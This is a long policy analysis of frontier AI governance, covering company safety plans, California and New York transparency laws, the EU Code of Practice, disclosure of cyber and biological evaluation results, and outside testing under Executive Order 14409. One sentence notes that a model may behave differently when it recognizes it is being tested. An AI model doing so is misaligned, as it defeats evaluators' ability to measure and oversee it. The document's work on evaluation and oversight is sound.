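The phrase "could significantly assist" lets the company decide whether its own product is dangerous. Under the second version, a model crosses the threshold if it completes a single takeover in 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model with only a 3 percent chance of success in each would cross it about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The clause on unfinished tests removes the company's incentive to stop testing early.

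A developer can call nearly any filter an "appropriate" safeguard. Under the second version, a filter that lets through one harmful request in ten would pass the required test only about 3 percent of the time. A company can satisfy "may consider pausing" with a brief discussion, whereas the second version bars wider release until the evaluator has a result and a named officer has signed. It also requires public disclosure if the company goes ahead anyway.

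The numbers are illustrative, and a checkable commitment can still be a poor one. A full plan would need a second threshold for finding new flaws in widely used software, which tests on these networks would not measure. Outsiders would also need access to the test records to check the results. Still, critics can point out which numbers are too lenient and by how much.

### How specific companies have been

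Most companies' plans have been closer to the first version. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' plans on 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each company's score on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

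| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Legislators can use the ceiling to answer the complaint that stricter commitments are impractical. Although a measure that suits one business may not suit another, at least one company had already made each of these commitments.

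Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance. None reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as large as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Some had also weakened their plans without clearly explaining why.

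The absolute scores deserve less weight than the comparisons. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. They also took their standard from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, co-wrote the study. Someone who thinks nuclear power is the wrong model for software would give higher marks, though only a very lenient standard would count "may consider" as a commitment.

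The plans of the three leading American developers differ most on cyber. Their biological thresholds, compared in the previous section, are closer together. The companies revise these documents often, so the comparison below is of dated versions, and later amendments may have changed the wording:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 |
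| Cyber threshold | No formal threshold | High: automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: doing so against many hardened critical systems, or devising new attacks on hardened targets | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| What crossing a threshold triggers | Stronger misuse safeguards and weight security | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A recommended security level and a reviewed argument that release is safe |
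| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

OpenAI has the most specific cyber thresholds of the three, and only OpenAI separates a level that restricts release from one that restricts development. Under its April 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating in November 2026, so a regulator should check what those safeguards are and when OpenAI specified them.

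Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which replaced the previous version in February 2026, separates what the company intends to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. But the policy did not require the limits Anthropic put on Mythos Preview in April, so outsiders have to rely on the company to keep taking cyber risk seriously.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

All three companies have also written plans that allow their commitments to depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 version allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's version 2.2 said the company might lower its safeguards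 in similar circumstances, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version said more broadly that the company's adoption of the plan might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model, one company's filters inconvenience its customers and stop few attackers. Anthropic took the argument further in version 3.0, warning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

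But the company that invokes the exception also profits from it. It must judge whether its rival's model is equally dangerous, usually without being able to test it properly and while losing customers. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. If each of two companies may relax its safeguards because the other has, both can do so without breaking their plans, leaving an attacker two poorly protected models to choose from.

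The state laws don't prohibit such clauses, and the Code contains a narrow one. A developer is exempt from the Code's security commitment if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. That is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, and outsiders can run the open model and compare. But the wording could also exempt a model that is less capable overall yet more capable in biology.

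A law could allow exceptions on similar terms. The rival's model should already be available to the public, not just announced, and an outside evaluator should have found it at least as capable as the developer's model in the relevant domain. The developer should then be allowed to relax only the safeguards for that domain, after public notice, and should have to restore them if the rival's model stops being available.

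### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restraints on the company's work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as voluntary actions. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

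The evidence suggests that managers chose the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision. He doesn't mention a threshold or a clause of the plan there. SB 1047 would have required measures like better protection for the weights before training starts, but SB 53 does not.

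The release pause is less clear-cut, because an ordinary preparedness plan should require a developer to hold back a model whose filters are too weak. A commitment may also have applied even though the pause was called voluntary. Anthropic has signed the EU Code, which would have required it to hold back or restrict a new model in Europe if it had judged that weak filters made the model's risk unacceptable.

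If the plan required the pause, Anthropic would breach SB 53 by ending it early, but if managers chose it, they can end it whenever they like. Outsiders also can't measure whether the condition "until the filters improve" has been met. California's ban on misleading statements would cover a company that falsely claimed to have paused, but not one that honestly changed its mind.

The six-week delay may not have slowed AI much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this wait to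 matter more if the company keeps it up as AI takes over AI research, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

These forecasts are uncertain, and they don't cover the delay's main purpose, which was to gain time to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of that work could be worthwhile even if the delay didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. Anthropic would have to show what it improved, and its progress would be much easier to judge if a plan had stated the required level of security in advance.

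### How much the law should prescribe

Both critics and admirers of Anthropic can cite this episode. The company did more than its rules appear to require, and put itself at some disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's account, American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such choices to the industry at all, because companies competing for customers and investors have the wrong incentives. Amodei also wants legislation, including a duty to assess risks every time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

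Discretion has advantages, because a legislature that wrote methods into law now would probably choose bad ones. Even a combination of the best commitments from all twelve companies scored only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. The chairs who led the EU chapter's drafting suggested revising it about every two years, and cyber tests go out of date much faster than that.

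Full discretion, though, encourages vague commitments under the state laws. Both laws require a developer to comply with its own plan, and a company can hardly violate the first specimen commitment, unlike the second. The more seriously a state enforces this duty, the more reason a company's lawyers have to write "may consider" wherever possible.

The best remedy is to require every plan to specify the same items and let developers choose most of the numbers. For each threshold, the plan would state the attacker, the test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, the safeguards that follow, the person who decides and the deadline for publishing any departure from the plan. Some companies would choose weak numbers, but regulators and journalists could then compare them with a competitor's. For governance, the law can prescribe an independent risk officer and an internal audit, because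 the methods are familiar from other industries and the peer ceiling is already 75 percent.

Lifland makes a more basic objection, saying that the AI Futures Project would rather cap the computation companies spend on AI research than block models that cross a threshold without matching safeguards. A cap may work better for automated AI research, because the danger builds up inside the company between releases. But it would do little about a finished model that can already help someone attack a hospital, so plans still need thresholds.

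New York could start without a new statute. Cooley notes that the state's regulator has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, including on further reporting or publication. California's agencies have no similar power, so the legislature would have to amend SB 53.

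## What evaluation results to publish and what to withhold

If an evaluation report has too little detail, nobody can judge the developer's claims, but a full account of a successful test could teach someone to repeat it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which details developers must publish and which they must give only to a regulator.

### What the laws require

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to AGORA's copy of the act, every frontier developer must give its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Only large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also report on catastrophic risk, by summarizing their risk assessments, the results, the extent to which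 third-party evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their plan. A system card containing the required information is enough.

A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so a release to a few chosen customers should trigger a transparency report. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count, and neither does use inside the company, which the developer covers in its confidential summaries to the state. New York requires an identical report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and sets the same deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

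The EU Code requires much more. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a Model Report must include every test result relevant to the model's large-scale risks. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how people scored on the same tasks. It must also justify its view that the risk is acceptable, give the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

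Signatories must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice stops a developer from picking the most reassuring examples, but a sample of five can miss alarming responses. If one response in five were alarming, the sample would include at least one about 67 percent of the time. If one in 50 were alarming, it would include at least one only about 10 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so routinely for the most dangerous abilities.

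| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The transparency report, with any redactions | A summary, only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only the regulator sees | Summaries of risk from internal use | The full Model Report, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
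| Updates | A new report for a substantially modified model | When the case for acceptable risk weakens, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Records | The text behind each redaction, for five years | Detailed test records, for at least ten years after release |

The American public therefore has a firmer right to a report, but the European regulator learns far more. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to request information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A new law could require developers to publish a report, as California does, and to send the regulator a full one, as the EU does. Developers that have signed the Code already write the full report, so sending a second copy to California or New York would take very little extra work.

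### A checklist for a readable result

None of these rules covers how developers should publish results so that outsiders can interpret them. The most developed standard for this is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological question sets and similar benchmarks. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Version 1, from August 2025, appears to be the latest edition. It doesn't fully cover uplift trials or red-teaming, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber.

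The following checklist draws on STREAM and works for both domains:

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which version the testers used and how it differs from the one customers get |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters were on or off, preferably with results for both |
| Tasks | What the tasks involve and how many there are, with one example |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, scaffold and budget |
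| Attempts | How many the model had at each task and how they count toward the score |
| Human baseline | Who the people were, how they scored, and whether they faced the same conditions |
| Uncertainty | A range around each score |
| Threshold | Which scores would indicate danger or safety, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
| Testers | Who designed, ran, graded and paid for the test |
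| Reasoning | How the result affected the decision, and what result would have changed it |

Several items are of little use without the others. In one of STREAM's example passages, a fictional developer records in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. The threshold is clear, but its reliability depends on the number of questions. If the test had only 33, a model able to answer 65 percent of such questions would score below 60 percent about a quarter of the time.

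### Two published results

Moonshot's October 2026 figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are a fairly good cyber example. The company described the tasks, the number of attempts and the effect of removing security material from training. But readers can't tell from the percentages alone how certain the results are. The four scores (90.5, 81, 33.3 and 85.7 percent) all fit a test of 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 19, 17, seven and 18. If the test was that small, removing the security material reduced the model's score by just two tasks. The standard error of the difference would be about 11 percentage points if the results were independent, more than the 9.5-point difference itself. A test with 42 tasks or another multiple of 21 would also fit, and a large one would make the reduction more convincing.

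Moonshot's threshold was also poor. It judged its model against closed models already on the market, a standard that gets easier to meet whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. Moonshot also ran the test internally, so outsiders could not check the scores.

For biology, the closest check of published results covers an older generation of models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. OpenAI's report included a virology troubleshooting test built by SecureBio. The report gave the test's answer format and a human baseline, but no range of uncertainty. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59 percent, so a reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at this work.

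When SecureBio later gave both models a harder version that required picking every correct answer instead of just one, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement because both models were near the highest score it could usefully measure. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after the o3 report, but it could have warned readers that the equal scores might reflect a limit of the test.

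Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of that test. Anthropic's report covered a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a project.

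For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one of the three reports met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. No report met the other seven. None printed an example question, fully described its elicitation or specified a result that would have overturned its conclusion. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies could not have aimed to meet it because it did not yet exist. Still, the 16 criteria suggest that companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other's best practices.

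### Information hazards in cyber and biology

A software flaw usually becomes safer to describe over time. A description helps attackers until the maker repairs the flaw and users install the repair, after which it mostly helps defenders, who can look for similar mistakes in other programs. The European Systemic Risk Board says the newest models can turn a known flaw into an attack within hours. If so, publishing the details on the day the maker releases the repair would expose everyone who hasn't installed it. Some hospital and factory equipment may never get the repair, so a developer might have to withhold those details for years.

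Some cyber information remains unsafe to publish even after software is repaired. One example is a scaffold that makes any model much better at breaking into networks, because it doesn't depend on a single flaw. The developer can describe the scaffold's general features in the public report and give the full version to the regulator.

A working method for making a biological weapon stays dangerous because human bodies can't be patched like software, and a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software update. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what not to publish: details about how to acquire weapons or carry out critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. A report can also be dangerous if it draws attention to a promising route. An attacker could learn what to ask a model from a table showing that it gives poor help with nine stages of a project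 and excellent help with the tenth.

Another reason to keep test questions private is that future models might train on the answers, but publishing a single example would do little harm. STREAM's example leaves out the pathogen and the method but keeps the type of task, the length of the answer and how hard the question is relative to the others. Readers can see that the test requires a detailed plan without learning anything useful to an attacker.

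### Three levels of disclosure

These differences suggest a public summary, a full report for the regulator and a classified annex for the few items that could endanger national security:

| Level | Any domain | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The ten checklist items, in general terms where necessary | Success rates, cost per success, and flaws that most users have repaired | Overall scores for each kind of test, the human baseline and a redacted sample question |
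| Full report to the regulator | Prompts, random sample outputs and disagreements among staff | Unrepaired flaws and the ways testers got past the filters | Scores for each stage of work, and red-team findings without hazardous detail |
| Classified annex | Intelligence about specific attackers | Flaws in military systems, and flaws that intelligence agencies are tracking | Tests based on secret knowledge of weapons programs, and hazardous methods that a model produced |

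The public summary should include the score and the threshold even when the result is alarming. If a developer could move an item to a more secret level because it was embarrassing, most bad results would end up there. Only the government should be able to place an item in the classified annex, and the public summary should say that an annex exists.

A state regulator may have no staff cleared to read such an annex. STREAM offers a partial solution, in which the developer shows the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. The statement should confirm that the body read the results and that they support the developer's public conclusion. CAISI could do this for a state, but the federal testing framework is unpublished, so the state would have trouble judging how much to rely on the confirmation.

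Evaluators can also publish results themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from two years of tests and finds that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. The public can learn about the general danger from pooled results without anyone's methods being exposed, but a hospital can't use them to decide whether a specific model is safe to use. SecureBio has published its own report on a pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5 and plans to publish more such reports when it considers them useful. A developer would find it hard to leave an alarming result out of its summary if the evaluator could publish the same result.

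### Redactions and how to check them

SB 53 lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. According to Morrison Foerster, the final RAISE Act contains similar grounds and duties.

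SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the text it redacts to the state, and an unredacted copy kept by the developer deters abuse only if an official might read it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the act that would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see unredacted safety plans. New York's financial regulator may be able to restore some of this access through its rule-making power.

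With access to the originals, a regulator could check a random sample. If ten of a developer's 50 redactions are unjustified, an official who reads ten chosen at random has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The regulator could also compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic disclosed using flexible token limits in its cyber tests and basing scores on five attempts in some of its weapons tests. A competitor would struggle to argue that its own number of attempts was a trade secret. Each cyber redaction should also have a review date, so that a developer can't keep citing a flaw that everyone fixed a year ago.

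But a dishonest developer may not need to redact anything. The state laws require only summaries, so a company can leave out an alarming test without having to justify a redaction. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. California's ban on misleading statements might cover a flagrant omission, but the state would first have to learn of the test. The simplest remedy is to require a public list of every dangerous-capability test the developer ran on the model, including those it abandoned. The list could give only the name, date and domain of each test and the location of its results.

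### How well companies disclose

The 2025 index that found substantive testing at only three of seven companies now has a successor. For the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, with each expert covering some or all of the subjects:

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
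|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

The risk-assessment grade is a better guide to evaluation reports than the information-sharing grade, because it covers dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials and outside testing. Companies can also raise their information-sharing grade through steps such as publishing the instructions built into their chatbots and signing international commitments. Anthropic's B+ therefore doesn't mean that readers can easily interpret its biological test scores.

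Even among the leading companies, none had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests. Reviewers also found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on automated AI research. Meta's grade was higher partly because it had run more internal and external tests.

These grades measure what companies disclose more reliably than what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, so a small difference between two grades means little. But the gap between the top three companies and the bottom four is too large to be explained by the choice of weights.

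Other trackers don't fill the gap. The nonprofit SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but it grades preparedness plans, not test results. Two projects by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, were last updated in September 2025. A regulator could fill much of the gap by scoring each new system card against a public checklist within a few weeks of release, while customers are still deciding whether to use the model.

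### Objections to disclosure

If a law asks only for summaries, reports will become boilerplate, as critics complain. A developer can write that it "conducted extensive testing and found the risk acceptable" for every model it releases. Specific questions make this harder, so in STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues asked for details such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answers, rather than asking how a developer built a test. They admit that a report can satisfy STREAM and still describe a bad test, but readers could then see that it was bad. A law could also require each report to compare the new model with the previous one on the same tasks, which a company couldn't do by reusing last year's text.

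Critics also worry that reports will guide attackers. Publishing methods and unrepaired flaws carries a serious risk of this, but publishing scores carries much less. Criminals can already try public models, and companies advertise their models' coding ability. STREAM also had biosecurity experts identify risky criteria, which it then changed or removed. The concern is strongest before a model is released, because a high score could encourage a foreign agency to steal the weights. The developer could give a regulator that score immediately, and the regulator could let it delay publication, up to a fixed limit, until the model is secure.

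The hardest objection to answer is that publishing results can hurt the companies that are most candid. A company that tests thoroughly and reports an alarming result may face bad headlines and lawsuits, while a careless competitor reports nothing and looks safe. In a small example from the 2026 index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The index then advised OpenAI to evaluate internal risks earlier. The advice was sound, but companies that had not disclosed this information avoided that criticism.

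Disclosure did not ruin OpenAI's standing, however, since the index still ranked it first for risk assessment. Legislators can make honesty less damaging by requiring every large developer to answer the same questions, so that a failure to answer is obvious. They should also penalize false statements and missing tests, not high scores. A developer that finds a dangerous ability and adds adequate safeguards has done what the law is meant to encourage, and its report should carry the least legal risk.

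## Checking developers' claims before release

An evaluation report can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be wrong, because the developer may have tested an early version of the model, used a poor scaffold, or lied. To check a reported score, someone outside the company has to test the model or inspect the company's records. The outsider may be an evaluator the developer hires, a government institute working by agreement, or a security agency testing in secret.

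### What a check requires

The access an outside evaluator needs depends on the claim it is checking. Verifying a capability score requires a version of the model with refusals and filters off, the developer's best scaffold and a generous budget. Verifying that the safeguards hold requires the version customers will get, and verifying that the developer reported every test it ran requires internal records. A developer that gives an evaluator only the customer version for a week can truthfully write that outside experts tested its model, even though they could not check its main claims.

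Cyber testing is fairly quick and cheap once the tests exist. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, the cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Eleven such runs would take almost 20 days in sequence or about two days in parallel, and the computing would cost less than $5,000. Most of the expense is paying staff to build the range and interpret the results. Biological testing is slower. The 2025 trial with novices took eight weeks in the laboratory, so a check of biological claims just before release will usually have to rely on question sets, agent tasks and red-teaming.

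Hired evaluators are an imperfect check because the developer chooses and pays them. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability that a competent evaluator would miss 30 percent of the time. If a developer hires three evaluators who work independently and publishes only the most favorable report, it has about a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7³) of having a clean report to publish. This can happen even if every evaluator is honest. A law could prevent it with little burden by requiring developers to name every evaluator they hired, including any whose report they didn't use.

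An evaluator also adds little by repeating the developer's own tests. If the developer's tests and the evaluator's different tests each miss a dangerous capability 30 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time. If the evaluator reruns the developer's tests, the figure stays close to 30 percent. A different test can reveal what the first one missed, as SecureBio's harder virology test did for OpenAI's o3.

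A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees and can run the same tests on every company's models. But it needs the companies' consent, and a developer that dislikes a harsh report can refuse to let the institute test its next model. Security agencies know more about foreign attackers than anyone else, but outsiders can't check the agencies' work for mistakes.

| | Evaluator hired by the developer | Government institute working by agreement | Security agencies under Executive Order 14409 |
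|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the contract allows | Can include versions with safeguards reduced or removed | The unreleased model, in secure storage |
| Time | Usually days or weeks, limited by the release date | Before and after release | Up to 30 days |
| Cost | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Taxpayers pay, from existing budgets |
| Expertise | Often deep in one domain | Several domains, with some access to secret information | Strongest on foreign hackers and secret flaws |
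| Independence | Weak toward the developer | Strong toward the developer, weaker toward politicians | Strong toward the developer, with no outside review |
| Likely to miss | Anything outside the contract | Models whose developers stay out | Biological risk, open-weight models and its own errors |

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, whoever is running it.

### Compulsory evaluation in the legislatures

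Legislators have repeatedly written outside evaluation into frontier AI bills and then taken it out. CSIS traces the changes:

| Text | What happened to the requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Absent at first, added in July 2025, removed before the final text | Developers disclose whether they used an outside evaluator |
| New York RAISE Act | Present at first, removed after fierce opposition | Same as California |
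| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Optional in the bill | Not yet law |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Required in the bill | Not close to passage |
| Illinois SB 315 | Kept | Required |
| EU Code of Practice | Kept in a reduced form | Required, with two exceptions |

Illinois will therefore be an important trial of the idea in the United States, though its audit duty doesn't start until January 2028. An audit also doesn't necessarily involve testing the model, since an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without running the model. If the plan is weak, the audit shows only that the company met weak commitments. Drafters who want an independent measurement of a model's capabilities have to require one explicitly.

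The EU AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external evaluation. The Code goes further by requiring external evaluation, but it exempts models similar to one already considered safe enough and developers that can't find adequate experts. Both exceptions are reasonable in principle but easy to stretch. Small differences between successive models can add up, so that the latest is very different from the one originally judged safe. A developer that starts looking for experts a week before release probably won't find any. A law that copies these exceptions should accept comparisons only with a model that an outsider has evaluated, and should specify how early and how publicly the developer must search.

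Companies objected that the Code's requirement went beyond the AI Act. The Act's wording supports this objection, but the Code is only one way to comply with the Act. CSIS also finds that industry generally prefers flexible rules that let each company decide according to its own products and business model. The practical objections are that each outside team with access to an unreleased model is another potential source of leaks, good evaluators are scarce, and a delay gives rivals who are only months behind time to catch up.

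Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on reducing risk by technical means, says companies should not "grade their own homework". The summer 2026 AI Safety Index supports his view, since it found that almost none of the leading companies had obtained a truly independent review of their tests. Outside checks can also help honest companies. Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, and they could have accused OpenAI of the same when it rated its Astra models Critical. AISI's statement that its own results supported those ratings was more persuasive than anything OpenAI could have said about itself.

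Legislators could meet most of the practical objections by limiting the requirement to large developers and to models near a threshold, and by letting evaluators work on the developer's own secure computers. The scarcity of evaluators is harder to solve and is a good reason to phase in the requirement, as Illinois is doing.

### What CAISI and the UK institute publish

CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It signed the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on May 5, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that these three agreements let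 the government test models before and after release, and that developers may provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Access to such versions is the right kind for measuring capability, but developers may also decline to provide them.

The public has learned little from these arrangements. In late 2024, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) and its British counterpart, AISI, published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, included scores for leading US models, but mainly for comparison. Neither publication would be of much use to a hospital trying to judge the risk from the newest American model.

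The center has since been involved in more work on methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. (CAISSI is the center's name in recent announcements.) Scale AI, which published the benchmark, sells data and testing services to AI companies, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. An agency that uses DualChem to compare Meta's models with a competitor's should disclose that connection. In November the center requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Better methods will help every evaluator, but the public can't learn from them whether a particular developer's claims are true.

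The center's independence is also in doubt. In May it had a new director, Chris Fall, who called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential. By November 8 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This doesn't mean that its tests are bad, but a president may have friends and enemies among the developers, and a state relying on the center could not tell whether politics had influenced a result.

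AISI has a much better record of publication. It has released results for Mythos Preview, both Astra models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and has been open about what its ranges leave out. But it also depends on developers for early access, and its results can come late. It published the Zero Energy results in December, weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but customers had to decide without them whether to use the model.

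A law could reduce this problem by making developers attach a short statement from any government institute that tested the model. The institute would state which version it tested, which domains it covered and whether its results support the developer's conclusion. If the institute hadn't finished testing, the developer would have to disclose that. American states should not rely on AISI alone, because it answers to the British government and has no duty to test against a threshold that matters in California.

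### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after the restricted release of Claude Mythos alarmed the administration. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things in consultation with other officials.

The order required a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and for determining the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It gives that determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

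They also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to covered models, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and public release may come later. If the developer gives its partners three weeks with the model, it needs a version ready for testing as much as 51 days before public release. That is enough time for a serious set of cyber tests. The extra weeks also give banks and power companies a chance to fix flaws that the model finds.

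The order provides no remedy if the testers find something alarming. It expressly rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and then ignore the result, without breaching the order. Under another clause, standard in such orders, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model can't rely on the order to sue.

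*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it builds "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's benchmarks and the review window. That seems right, because if Congress later made review compulsory, the testers and procedures would already exist.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. Participating companies may have to answer probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. Collecting these details in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers. The order also relies on existing appropriations, which leaves its funding unclear.

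### A framework that remains secret

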